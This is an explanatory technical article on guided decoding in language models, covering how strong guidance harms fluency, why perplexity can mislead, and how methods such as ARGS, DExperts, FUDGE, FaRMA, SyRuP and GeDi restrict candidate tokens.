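# Restricting candidate tokens and scheduling guidance to preserve fluency in guided decoding

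## What is guided decoding, and how can it damage text?

Guided decoding steers a language model while it writes. At each step, a second system, the guide, scores possible next words for a desired property, such as politeness, positive sentiment or relevance to a topic. The decoding program combines these scores with the language model's own and chooses a word. The guide can be a reward model (a model that predicts which answers people prefer), a classifier or another language model. Guidance does not change the weights of the base model, the one being guided, so a developer can switch guides or adjust the strength of guidance between requests.

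Mild guidance usually leaves the text readable, but strong guidance can make it ungrammatical, repetitive or incoherent. This damage happens in two ways, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

### How a language model picks the next token

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to one by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The decoding program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

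Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, often after dividing the logits by a number called the temperature. A temperature below one shifts probability towards the more likely tokens.

Neither greedy decoding nor plain sampling does well on open-ended text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large, a 762-million-parameter model, continue the openings of 5,000 web documents. With greedy decoding, 73.66% of the continuations ended in a loop, meaning that the same phrase occurred at least three times at the end, compared with 0.28% of human texts. Loops persist because each repetition of a phrase raises the probability that the model assigns to the next one. Plain sampling hardly ever looped, but it produced nonsense and made-up words such as "umidauda".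 Holtzman and colleagues attributed this to the tail, the tens of thousands of tokens that each have a very low probability but together receive too much.

The usual remedy is to sample only from a candidate set. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p. Both methods set the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescale those of the tokens they keep. With a fixed k, a small value discards good options when hundreds of nouns could follow, and a large value admits bad ones when one word is nearly certain. The nucleus grows when probability is spread over many tokens and shrinks when it is concentrated on a few. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later gave such cuts a theoretical basis in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proving that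 discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution of the language.

### The guidance formula

Write p(v) for the base model's probability of token v, r(v) for the guide's score and w for the guidance weight. Guided decoding then draws from a new distribution q:

q(v) = p(v) · exp(w · r(v)) / Z

Z is the sum of p(v) · exp(w · r(v)) over all tokens, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding w · r(v) to each logit before the softmax has the same effect. At w = 0 the guide has no influence. Adding a constant to all the guide's scores doesn't change the probabilities, since they depend only on the differences between tokens' scores. If one token scores one point more than another, the guide multiplies its probability relative to the other's by e^w, which is 2.7 at w = 1, 148 at w = 5 and 2,981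 at w = 8.

Many methods are versions of this rule. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) adds a weighted reward to the base model's output. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) multiplies the base model's probabilities by a classifier's estimate of the probability that the finished text will have the wanted attribute. *DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) uses the difference between the logits of two other language models as its guide, one model for desirable text and one for undesirable text.

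The exponential form has a justification. KL divergence measures how far the guided distribution has moved from the base model's:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(v) · log( q(v) / p(v) )

It is zero when the two distributions agree and becomes large when q puts weight on tokens to which p gives almost none. Now look for the q that maximises the average guide score minus β times the KL divergence, where β is the price of leaving the base model. *EXACT* (2026) contains the derivation for whole responses, and the algebra for single tokens is identical. One adds a multiplier λ for the condition that the probabilities sum to one and sets the derivative for each token to zero:

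r(v) − β · ( log( q(v) / p(v) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0

Solving for q(v) gives p(v) · exp(r(v)/β) times a constant, which is the guidance formula with w = 1/β. The objective is strictly concave, so this maximum is unique.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* that the KL term is meant to preserve the base model's competence and fluency. A large w means a small β, and so a weak penalty for departing from what the base model would have written. One of their examples also shows why someone would want a large w. A base model answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user scores the neutral response 2 and the left-leaning one 1. At w = 1, the formula raises the probability of the neutral response to only about 23%. Raising it to 94% requires w = 5.

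The formula is optimal only for the estimated scores it receives. A reward model normally scores finished answers, but the ideal score for a token is the reward that the completed text will receive. Wang and colleagues call the lack of access to this future reward the key challenge of steering at decoding time. Methods approximate it in different ways, and every approximation makes errors that the formula then multiplies.

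### Measuring the damage

Studies of guided decoding mostly rely on three automatic measures of text quality. Perplexity expresses how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens it is

exp( −(1/n) · Σ log P(token | preceding tokens) )

If a model gives every token of a text a probability of one in twenty, the text's perplexity under that model is 20. Researchers usually compute perplexity with a different model from the one that wrote the text and treat low values as a sign of fluency.

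Distinct-n measures the variety of a text or set of texts. It is the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) divided by the total length. For example, "Dog dog dog dog" has a distinct-1 of 0.25.

Embedding-based coherence measures how close a continuation stays to its prompt in meaning. An embedding model turns the prompt and the continuation into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. Khanov and colleagues use SimCSE as the embedding model.

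### When guidance lifts the tail

An illustrative calculation, with invented numbers, shows how a small mistake by the guide can ruin a text. Suppose that at some step the base model puts 95% of its probability on plausible tokens and 5% on the tail. The guide wrongly gives +1 to a few tail tokens that hold a hundredth of the tail's mass, or 0.05% of the total. It gives 0 to everything else. The formula multiplies the mass of the favoured tokens by e^w, so the tail's share becomes

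(0.0495 + 0.0005 · e^w) / (0.9995 + 0.0005 · e^w)

At w = 2, tail tokens hold 5.3% of the probability, which readers would be unlikely to notice. Their share rises to about 11.5% at w = 5 and about 62% at w = 8. Between w = 5 and w = 8, the KL divergence rises from 0.27 to 3.9 nats. If the odds were the same at every position, a 20-token stretch would contain no tail tokens 36% of the time without guidance, 9% of the time at w = 5, and almost never at w = 8.

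Removing the tail before applying the guide's scores keeps its share at zero for every weight, because zero times e^w is still zero. Liu and colleagues do this by setting the logits of all tokens outside the base model's top-k or nucleus set to minus infinity. In the example, nothing else changes, since the guide scores all the plausible tokens alike. Real guides damage an uncut distribution more than this one does, because the tail contains tens of thousands of tokens and the guide can score any of them wrongly.

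This kind of damage was easy to see in early chatbots. In *What makes a good conversation?*, See, Roller and colleagues (2019) rewarded rare words to make the replies of an LSTM, a type of network that predates today's language models, less generic. When a user said they were studying law, the chatbot with the reward's weight set to 3 sensibly asked how long they had been studying. At weight 7 it replied "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test", and at weight 10 it produced a string of unrelated foreign-looking words. The guide was working correctly, since it rewarded rareness and rare words are in the tail. See and colleagues also found that the weight at which replies turned into nonsense differed from one example to the next, which makes it hard to choose one safe setting.

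*Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection* (2026) also reports a sharp rise in perplexity when guidance is too strong. The method mixes n-gram statistics from a chosen body of text into the logits. With *Don Quixote* as the source, the base model's perplexity on the output fell from 43.4 without guidance to 21.1 at a weight of 0.1, but exceeded 1,500 at a weight of 0.8.

### When guidance repeats plausible words

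Cutting off the tail doesn't help when guided text repeats ordinary words too often, because each word would be a fine choice on its own. See and colleagues ran into this problem too. When they rewarded question words, the chatbot could answer "What???????" or "Who? When? How?". When they rewarded closeness to the user's last line, it answered a question about going out for coffee with "Not often, usually with drinks, espresso, latte, tea, etc."

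The clearest record of a full collapse is in the appendix to Yang and Klein's paper, and it concerns a baseline, not their own method. This simple form of weighted decoding adds a fixed number to the logit of every word on a topic list. To choose the number, Yang and Klein generated 60 samples per setting from GPT-2 Medium with a list of fantasy words:

| Weight | Use of listed words | Grammaticality | Perplexity | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
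|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 34.5 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 34.9 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 34.7 | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 1.90 | 0.47 | 14.5 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 16 | 2.32 | 0.40 | 8.4 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 32 | 2.35 | 0.41 | 7.5 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

When the guidance weight increases from 4 to 8, the proportion of distinct unigrams falls from 0.33 to 0.04, and the average score from a separate grammar model falls from 0.79 to 0.47. At weight 8, the output is the word list repeated over and over. Perplexity nevertheless improves from 34.7 to 14.5, and it keeps improving as the text gets worse.

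The collapse probably has two causes. First, the bonus does not depend on the text so far, so a word that has appeared ten times gets the same increase as a new one. Second, the base model reinforces repetition. Holtzman and colleagues measured this feedback and found that once a phrase has appeared a few times, the model assigns a high probability to another repetition. The repeated word then belongs in any candidate set made up of the base model's most likely tokens. Yang and Klein sampled from only ten tokens per step, and the text still collapsed. However, they do not state whether they cut the list to ten before or after adding the bonus, so the run is not a conclusive test of tail removal.

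### Why low perplexity can mislead

Repetitive text can get a good, low perplexity score because it is easy to predict. In Yang and Klein's main experiment, on seven topics at weight 4, the baseline's text had a perplexity of 33.8 under the older GPT model, better than the 37.1 of unguided text. But human raters gave the baseline 2.50 out of 5 for fluency, while unguided text got 4.11 in a separate comparison. Perplexity also depends on the language model used to measure it. Under Transformer-XL, the baseline's perplexity averaged 7,802, with an enormous spread between samples, while unguided text scored 34.1.

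Holtzman and colleagues had already argued that good text should have a perplexity near that of human writing, which was 12.38 in their tests. Text from greedy decoding had a perplexity of 1.50, and most of it repeated itself in loops. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.95 came closest to the human value, at 13.13.

The problem persists in better models. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3 and SmolLM3 models by prompting, fine-tuning and altering their internal activations. None of these methods is guided decoding, but measuring fluency poses the same problem. Across 48 averages, one for each combination of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and a large language model's fluency ratings was zero. One model, steered towards carrots, kept writing "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot", which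 is very predictable, and so has low perplexity, but is useless. Fine-tuned models, by contrast, wrote florid, fluent prose with high perplexity. The type-token ratio, which is distinct-1 for a single text, had a correlation of 0.81 with rated fluency.

That ratio worked because the failures in the study were mostly repetitions. It would score See and colleagues' string of foreign-looking words highly, because hardly any of them repeat. Perplexity would flag that string but miss the carrots example. Similarity scores can also mislead. The coffee reply, with its list of drinks, scored 0.72 for similarity to the user's line, while the unguided reply scored −0.02. The similarity score was also the guide in that case, so it is a poor measure of the result. Detecting both kinds of damage requires at least one measure of surprise and one of repetition, and preferably human readers.

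There is also a theoretical reason to distrust perplexity. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a compact decoder-only transformer (the architecture behind most current language models) predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that it predicts wrongly despite giving it very low perplexity.

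All this complicates the finding that a little guidance improves fluency. *Commitment Before Realization* (2026) reports on masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks across a text instead of writing from left to right. On all seven tasks, perplexity was lowest at a guidance weight of 0.5, where it was below its value without guidance. At a weight of 4, it was 3.6 to 11.2 times the minimum, which is convincing evidence of damage. But perplexity can't show whether the text at a weight of 0.5 was better or only more predictable.

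On automatic measures, moderate guidance does little harm to the text of current models. When Wang and colleagues applied the ARGS rule to Qwen3-8B on a set of assistant prompts, the average reward rose from 2.76 to 3.23, while coherence went from 0.61 to 0.62 and diversity from 0.80 to 0.78. But they had first tried a range of guidance weights and picked the best one below the point where the output started to degrade. Khanov and colleagues found that past a certain weight even the reward begins to fall, so increasing the guidance further can make the text worse without improving the reward.

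### Four families of safeguard

Lowering the guidance weight w also protects the text, so a safeguard has to be judged by the quality it preserves at the same reward. Existing safeguards fall into four families. Restricting the candidate set limits guidance to tokens to which the base model already assigns high probability. Limiting or blending the signal bounds the guide's scores, or mixes the guided distribution with the base model's, so that no single score can dominate. Scheduling varies the guidance weight across positions in the text. Guiding only some steps leaves the remaining tokens to the base model alone.

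## How is guidance kept to the base model's likely tokens?

A common safeguard is to keep only the base model's most likely tokens at each step, add the guide's scores to their logits, and select one of them. Published methods differ in how many tokens they keep, what kind of guide they use, and whether they narrow the set again after adding the guide's scores.

### One step of ARGS, worked through

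ARGS adds a weighted reward to the base model's score for each of its k most likely tokens. Khanov and colleagues illustrate a step with the prompt "Hacking a bank account" and three candidate tokens. The program appends each token to the prompt and runs the reward model on the result.

| Next token | Base model's score | Reward | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| requires | 0.75 | 0.32 | 1.39 |
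| is | 0.63 | 0.78 | 2.19 |
| can | 0.51 | 0.54 | 1.59 |
| money | 0.07 | none | −∞ |

The combined scores imply a guidance weight of 2, since 0.63 + 2 × 0.78 = 2.19 and the other two candidates' scores fit the same formula. Guidance changes the greedy choice from "requires", which continues with "obtaining access to", to "is", which continues with "considered illegal and unethical". A much smaller weight would have been enough, because "is" outscores "requires" once the weight exceeds about 0.26. Above 1.09, "can" also outscores "requires".

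The token "money" is outside the candidate set, so its score is minus infinity and it can't be chosen, whatever its reward. If the program had scored it like the candidates, any reward above 1.06 would have given it the highest score, and the text would have begun "Hacking a bank account money". Such a reward is plausible because Khanov and colleagues trained their reward model to compare finished answers, so its score for an ungrammatical fragment could be almost anything.

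ARGS can take the candidate with the highest combined score or, in its stochastic version, sample from the candidates. At a temperature of 1, the scores in the table raise the probability of "is" from 33% without guidance to 50%. "Can" gets 27%, and the sampled version would still write "requires" 22% of the time. In their main experiments, Khanov and colleagues used the ten most likely tokens, with a weight of 1.5 for a LLaMA model and 2 for OPT models. They also tried sets of 40 tokens. They chose the LLaMA settings for the highest average reward on validation data, without directly considering fluency.

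### Other guides and their candidate sets

Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, describe a method called RAD that closely resembles the stochastic version of ARGS. RAD takes the 20 or 50 largest logits, appends each of these tokens to the text and obtains a reward between 0 and 1 for each result. It then samples from

softmax( z + β · ρ )

where z holds the candidates' logits, ρ their rewards, and β is the guidance weight. At β = 10, for example, a candidate with a reward of 0.9 gains a factor of e³, or about 20, over a candidate with a reward of 0.6.

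RAD's reward model is better suited to unfinished text than a model trained only on complete answers. Deng and Raffel fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to predict a text's final rating from each of its prefixes, giving longer prefixes more weight in the training loss. The detoxification ratings came from two million comments that people had scored for toxicity, and the sentiment ratings came from product and film reviews.

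FUDGE considers only the base model's 200 most likely tokens. For each one, it adds the token's logit to the logarithm of a classifier's estimated probability that the finished text will have the desired attribute. In Yang and Klein's example, where the attribute is formality, the candidates include "want", but the method samples "prefer".

Several classifiers can guide decoding at once. To complete a rhyming couplet, Yang and Klein added the log-probabilities of three classifiers, which judged metre, rhyme and whether the sentence would end in the right place. For topics, they averaged the log-probabilities that each word on a topic list would appear later in the text, and multiplied the average by 4. In both tasks, FUDGE then narrowed the candidates a second time, sampling from the ten tokens with the highest combined scores. For translation, it chose the highest-scoring token.

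A log-probability is never positive, so FUDGE's classifier can lower a token's score but not raise it. A token becomes more likely only when the classifier lowers the scores of other tokens by more. Guidance is therefore fairly mild when several plausible tokens suit the attribute, and much stronger when hardly any do.

Liu and colleagues call the two language models that guide DExperts the expert (for desirable text) and the anti-expert (for undesirable text). One step goes as follows:

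1. The base model computes its logits, and the program finds the nucleus at p = 0.9.
2. The program sets every logit outside the nucleus to minus infinity.
3. It adds α · (expert logit − anti-expert logit) to each remaining logit, where α is the guidance weight.
4. It applies the softmax and samples from the result, with no further cut.

For detoxification, Liu and colleagues set α to 2 and trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 toxic comments. In their example, the prompt is "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", and the anti-expert gives "her" a higher logit than "his" as the next word. Subtracting its logits therefore makes "her" less likely, even though the word is harmless. For sentiment, they used film reviews and a weight of 3.2.

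Of these four methods, only DExperts, with its nucleus, lets the number of candidates vary from step to step.

### Why the order matters

A program can also add the guide's scores first and cut the list afterwards, which may give a very different result. In an invented example with three tokens, the text so far is "She poured a cup of", the guidance weight is 2, and the guide has given a badly mistaken score to "umbrella". The cut keeps two tokens in either order.

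| Token | Base probability | Guide's score | Guided, no cut | Cut, then guided | Guided, then cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.60 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0 |
| coffee | 0.38 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| umbrella | 0.02 | 2.5 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.74 |

Making the cut before applying guidance removes "umbrella", but the guide still moves "coffee" above "tea". If the cut comes last, the program ranks tokens by their guided scores, which put "umbrella" first. The cut then removes "tea", the base model's most likely token, and raises the probability of the mistaken "umbrella" from 65% to 74%.

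A nucleus also fails to exclude "umbrella" if the program computes it after applying guidance. At p = 0.9, the base model's nucleus contains only "tea" and "coffee", which have a combined probability of 0.98. The guided distribution's nucleus contains all three tokens, because its two most likely tokens, "umbrella" and "coffee", have a combined probability of only 0.87.

For this reason, Liu and colleagues remove unlikely tokens before applying guidance, a precaution that is particularly important for their kind of guide. Adding a difference of logits amounts to multiplying each token's probability by the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, raised to the power α. In the tail, both probabilities are tiny and based on little evidence. Suppose the expert gives an irrelevant token a probability of one in a million and the anti-expert gives it one in a hundred million. The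 difference may have nothing to do with toxicity, but the ratio is 100, so at α = 2 the token's probability is multiplied by 10,000.

RAD and ARGS also restrict the candidates before applying guidance. FUDGE restricts them both before and after, first to 200 and then to ten. The first limit is loose. When the base model is nearly certain of the next word, the hundredth candidate may be nonsense, but it is still among the 200, and the classifier can raise it into the final ten. FUDGE's couplets suggest that something like this may happen under a demanding constraint. Most of the words the base model would naturally write next break the metre or miss the rhyme, so the classifiers lower their scores and less likely words move up. Yang and Klein found that the couplets had more varied vocabulary than the base model's attempts, and suggested that the difficult constraint may have forced the method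 into lower-probability regions of the base model's distribution. One failed line reads "and for the joy of thee, and for love's,.... I,."

Commas and full stops are probably among the base model's 200 most likely tokens at most steps, and may often be in the top ten, so a tighter first cut might not have prevented that line. But it would have stopped the classifiers from promoting rare words.

Cutting the candidate list after guidance is still useful because it removes the thousands of tail tokens that the guide has not promoted, which plain sampling would occasionally pick. It fails only on tokens that rank high because of the guide, and these become more numerous as the guidance weight rises.

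### Saving computation or protecting fluency

Developers may restrict candidate tokens to save computation or to keep the text fluent. A guide that needs less compute justifies a larger set when the aim is to save computation, but a set restricted for fluency should stay small however little compute the guide needs.

Yang and Klein restrict FUDGE's candidates to save computation. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and the classifier must evaluate each candidate separately, so keeping only the top 200 cuts the number of evaluations by a factor of about 250. They describe the top 200 as an approximation to the full distribution, and they list this restriction among the reasons FUDGE can't guarantee the desired attribute. On this view, the whole vocabulary would be the ideal candidate set.

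Khanov and colleagues explain that ARGS considers only the top k tokens to limit the search to probable ones. This limit both keeps the candidates plausible and saves computation, but their analysis of k is mostly about time. Each step needs one run of the base model and k runs of the reward model, so they see it as an advantage that ten candidates do about as well as 40. They expect the base model's term in the combined score to keep the text coherent, and they treat the guidance weight as the way to trade coherence against reward.

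Deng and Raffel present RAD's restriction as part of ordinary top-k sampling and focus on reducing the computation needed to score each candidate. In their reward model, as in most language models that write from left to right, appending a token doesn't change the internal results for earlier tokens, so the program can store those results and process only the new token. For k candidates at each of m steps, this reduces the number of tokens processed from the order of km² to km. With 20 candidates and 100 steps, the total falls from about 101,000 tokens to 2,000. However, the stored results take up memory for every candidate, which Deng and Raffel list as a limitation because it slows generation.

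The amount of extra computation also depends on the relative sizes of the two models. Deng and Raffel estimate that RAD multiplies the computation needed for decoding by 3.4 when GPT-2 Small guides GPT-2 Large, which is only a few times bigger. When the same small model guides the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, the increase is about 3%. In 2023, there was already little need to restrict candidates just to save computation when a small model guided a much larger one.

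Only Liu and colleagues give fluency as their explicit reason, carrying the usual removal of the tail over to guided decoding. The design of DExperts confirms that economy had nothing to do with it. The expert and the anti-expert are themselves language models, and each computes logits for the whole vocabulary in a single run. By the time the program discards a token, it could have had the guide's score for that token at no extra cost. (GeDi, which has a filter of its own, also obtains scores for all tokens from a language model.)

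Limited access to a model can also restrict the candidate tokens. When Liu and colleagues applied DExperts to GPT-3, the API returned log-probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens, which limited their candidate set to those tokens. Toxicity still fell to about the same level as with GPT-2, whose full logits they could see.

### Reward models that score the whole vocabulary

*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes FaRMA, a reward model that removes most of the remaining computation. The usual reward model takes the text with one candidate token attached and returns one score. FaRMA takes only the text so far and returns a score for every possible next token, just as a language model returns a logit for every token, so it needs only one run per step, however many candidates there are.

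On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts to summarise, ARGS with the older kind of reward model took an average of 19.4 seconds per generation, while FaRMA took 2.99. Most of the difference comes from the number of model runs. An average ARGS summary needed about 60 runs of the base model and 597 of the reward model, or ten per token. FaRMA needed about 53 of each. The base model was a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and the reward models started from the same network, so a run of either took about as much compute.

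A smaller guide saves more time. Rashid and colleagues also steered a 2.8-billion-parameter model on a set of dialogue prompts. Generating 50 responses took five minutes with a FaRMA model of equal size and two minutes with a 400-million-parameter version. The base model alone also took two minutes, to the nearest minute. The smaller guide achieved a lower reward than the larger one.

Scoring all tokens at once also makes a new kind of training possible. Rashid and colleagues want the score of an unfinished text to equal the reward of its best possible completion. They alternate between two training objectives. One is the standard comparison of preferred and rejected full answers. The other penalises any departure from the rule

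V(text) = max over next tokens v of V(text + v)

so that each score matches the highest score one token further on. Checking this rule requires the maximum over the whole vocabulary. An older reward model would need tens of thousands of runs to find it, and FaRMA needs one.

Rashid and colleagues support this choice with a counterexample to guides that predict the average reward of the base model's own completions. Suppose the base model completes one opening with a response whose reward is 6 half the time and −6 the other half, and always completes another opening with a response whose reward is 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so a guide based on averages scores the second opening higher and makes the best response harder to reach. The maximum rule scores the first opening 6 and the second 4. Rashid and colleagues prove that, with unlimited training data and a sufficiently flexible model, their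 method never scores an opening of the best response below any other opening.

However, the maximum rule ignores how likely the base model is to write the best completion. This matters for fluency because the guide can favour openings whose good endings depend on unlikely tokens. The first opening, for example, is worth 6 only if later steps steer the text away from the response worth −6, which the base model would write half the time if it continued on its own. In practice, the maximum also covers thousands of tokens for which the training data offer little evidence, and taking the largest of many uncertain estimates tends to select overestimates.

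Restricting candidates by their base-model probabilities would limit both problems during decoding, but FaRMA's published algorithm restricts them only after applying guidance. It adds the weighted rewards to the base model's log-probabilities across the whole vocabulary, keeps the k tokens with the highest combined scores, and samples from those. In the three-token example, this order allows "umbrella" to remain a candidate.

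It is hard to tell whether fluency suffered, because Rashid and colleagues didn't measure it separately. They measured the average reward, GPT-4's judgements of pairs of responses, and the overlap between different responses to the same prompt. GPT-4 would probably mark down obvious gibberish. FaRMA's dialogue responses overlapped less with one another than the base model's did (0.24 against 0.29 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences), but both useful variety and stray tokens would lower the overlap.

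One-pass reward models therefore remove the need for a small candidate set for speed, but restricting candidates still helps keep the text fluent. With older reward models, scoring every token was too slow, so developers had to cut the list first, which also gave fluency some protection. With FaRMA, developers have to add that protection deliberately. This would take very little work, since the program could set the logits outside the base model's top k or nucleus to minus infinity before adding the vector of rewards.

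### A current method that keeps the restriction

Kim, Kang and Kim (2026), in *SyRuP*, cut first even though their guide is cheap. Their method helps a model to follow its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives before the user's first message. It chooses among the base model's ten most likely tokens by taking the highest value of

ℓ(v) + 0.05 · r(v) + 2 · Δ(v)

Here ℓ(v) is the base model's logit. The reward r(v) comes from a small network that Kim and colleagues trained on pairs of responses, one of which followed the system prompt better. The last term, Δ(v), is the difference between the token's logit with the real system prompt and with a neutral placeholder. It needs no training but requires a second run of the base model at every step.

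Kim and colleagues keep only ten tokens to steer the text without overriding the base model's fluency, and to avoid computing rewards for the whole vocabulary. The second reason seems minor. The small network produces one vector per step, and a token's reward is the product of that vector and a stored vector for the token. The base model computes logits for every token in the same way, so rewards for the full vocabulary would take about as much computation as one more pass through the base model's final layer.

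In timings on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, guidance from the reward alone increased the time per token by 4%. The complete method took 2.18 times as long as unguided decoding, mainly because of the second run for Δ. ARGS took 5.13 times as long and used more than three times as much memory as SyRuP.

The fluency reason matters more, because Δ is a difference of logits and has the same weakness for unlikely tokens as the guide in DExperts. For example, the base model's most likely token might have a logit of 12 with either prompt, while another token has a logit of 3 with the real system prompt and −2 with the placeholder. The second token is about 8,000 times less likely than the first, but its Δ is 5. With a weight of 2, its total is 13, which beats the first token's 12 if we ignore the small reward term. A token this unlikely will usually fall outside the top ten and be removed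 by the cut, but it could be inside at a step where the base model gives almost all the probability to one token.

Kim and colleagues found that 9.8% of the tokens SyRuP selected from the candidate set were compromises, ranked first by none of its three terms (the base model, the reward and Δ) taken separately. Such choices are fairly safe when all ten candidates would make sense, so the guide can then have quite a strong influence without producing nonsense.

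Kim and colleagues do not consider the restriction sufficient. A large language model gave lower ratings when they raised either guidance weight well above its chosen value, and they warn that SyRuP may still favour high-reward tokens that make the text less fluent, relevant or natural. They propose calibrating the rewards, estimating their uncertainty and adapting the guidance weight during generation.

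## How does GeDi's filter work?

GeDi, short for generative discriminator, also discards candidate tokens before choosing one, but it ranks them by the guide's scores instead of the base model's probabilities. Its filter can therefore remove the base model's most probable token and keep an improbable one. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) say the filter is useful for "steering generation more aggressively", so its purpose is stronger control rather than fluency. The settings below come from that preprint, which preceded the 2021 conference version.

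### A class probability for every token

GeDi's guide is a small class-conditional language model, which predicts text differently depending on the control code that precedes it, such as "positive" or "negative". At each step, GeDi runs the guide twice on the same text, once with the code for the wanted class and once with the opposite code. It then uses Bayes' rule to estimate which class the text belongs to.

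Salesforce's *GeDi*, an explanation from the software company that developed the method, illustrates the rule with the sentence "It was amazing, I loved it!" The guide's average loss (the negative log-probability per token) is 2.4 with the positive code and 2.9 with the negative one. The sentence is easier to predict as positive text, so it probably is positive. If the two classes are equally common, the probability of the wanted class c, called the class posterior, is

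P(c | text) = P(text | c) / ( P(text | c) + P(text | opposite class) )

The sentence has about eight tokens, so the total difference in loss is 4, the odds are e⁴ to 1, and the posterior is about 98%. (GeDi also divides the log-probabilities by the length of the text, which gradually reduces the influence of each new token.)

During generation, the two runs give the probability of every possible next token under each code. The program can therefore compute the posterior of the text with each possible token added, all at once. According to Salesforce, a guide with 345 million parameters adds about 60% to the computing time of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. As with DExperts, the program scores every token before discarding any, so the filter does not reduce the number of times the guide runs.

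Comparing the two codes also cancels out what they have in common. A guide trained on film reviews gives "cinematic" a high probability with either code, so the word hardly changes the posterior. Salesforce continued a passage from a book using the guide alone with the positive code, and the text turned into a film review. When they used the contrast between the codes to guide GPT-2 instead, the continuation stayed a story and had a warm tone.

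### From posterior to candidate set

Write c(v) for the posterior after adding token v. With p(v) and Z as in the guidance formula, one step then continues as follows:

1. The program computes a weighted probability for every token, P_w(v) = p(v) · c(v)^ω / Z.
2. It sorts the tokens by c(v), highest first.
3. It keeps tokens from the top of this list until they hold at least ρ of the weighted probability.
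4. It also keeps every other token for which c(v) exceeds τ.
5. It sets the probabilities of all remaining tokens to zero and rescales the rest.

The weighted probability is given by the guidance formula, with the logarithm of the posterior as the guide's score and ω as the guidance weight. Krause and colleagues set ω to 30, ρ to 0.2 and τ to 0.8. The τ rule keeps tokens that fit the wanted class well but rank too low to count towards ρ.

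An exponent of 30 greatly amplifies moderate differences in the posterior. A token with a posterior of 0.9 gains a factor of about 190,000 over one with 0.6. The effect is much smaller near one, where a token with 0.99 gains a factor of only 3.4 over one with 0.95. When several plausible tokens all have posteriors close to one, the base model's probabilities still largely determine which is chosen.

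### A step with five tokens

Suppose the text so far is "We liked the hotel and stayed for two", the wanted class is positive sentiment, and the vocabulary has only five tokens. The probabilities and posteriors are invented.

| Token | Base probability | Posterior | Weighted probability | Filter | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nights | 90% | 0.78 | 65.5% | removed | 0 |
| hours | 7.9% | 0.50 | almost 0 | removed | 0 |
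| weeks | 2% | 0.82 | 6.5% | kept by τ | 19% |
| wonderful | 0.1% | 0.95 | 27.0% | kept by ρ | 78% |
| love | 0.001% | 0.99 | 0.9% | kept by ρ | 3% |

The program starts with "love", which has the highest posterior but only 0.9% of the weighted probability. Adding "wonderful" brings the total to 27.9%, above the required 20%, so the ρ rule adds no more tokens. The τ rule then adds "weeks", whose posterior is just over the 0.8 threshold, but excludes "nights", whose posterior is 0.02 below it.

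The weighting alone would have left "nights" as the most probable token. The filter removes "nights", so "wonderful" becomes the most probable, even though the base model gives it a probability 900 times lower. The phrase can still be completed grammatically, for example as "two wonderful nights", but "love" also passed the filter and would have made the phrase ungrammatical. A nucleus at p = 0.9, computed from the base model's probabilities, would have kept only "nights".

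The base model's probabilities do affect the filter, through the ρ condition. Suppose the base probability of "wonderful" were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, with the difference going to "hours". "Love", "wonderful" and "weeks" would then hold only 13.4% of the weighted probability together. To reach 20%, the program would also have to keep the next token on the list, "nights", which has 86.6% and would again be the most probable token. In general, when ρ is 0.2, the filter can never remove a token with more than 80% of the weighted probability, because the other tokens can't reach 20% without it.

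This protection is weaker than it may look, because the weighted probabilities already include the posterior raised to the power of 30. Many tokens together can also make up the required 20%. In GPT-2's full vocabulary, a thousand tokens with a base probability of one in a million and a posterior of 0.99 would together outweigh "nights" in the example. They would satisfy the ρ condition, and the filter would remove "nights" even though each of them is negligible. The τ rule doesn't depend on the base model, so it keeps any token with a high enough posterior, however improbable the token is as English.

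Salesforce describes the result as picking words that are probable under GPT-2 and also lead to the desired attribute. The weighted probability increases with both, but at a weight of 30, a high posterior can make up for a very low base probability.

### Why ordinary words can lose

Grammatical words are particularly vulnerable to this kind of filter. *Air-Decoding* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the prompt "The painting" with positive sentiment as the target. A guide conditioned on positive text gives "good" a probability of 0.1 and "of" a probability of 0.03, while a guide conditioned on negative text gives them 0.01 and 0.05. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of the positive class is 0.909 for "good" and 0.375 for "of", even though "The painting of" is a natural opening and "The painting good" isn't.

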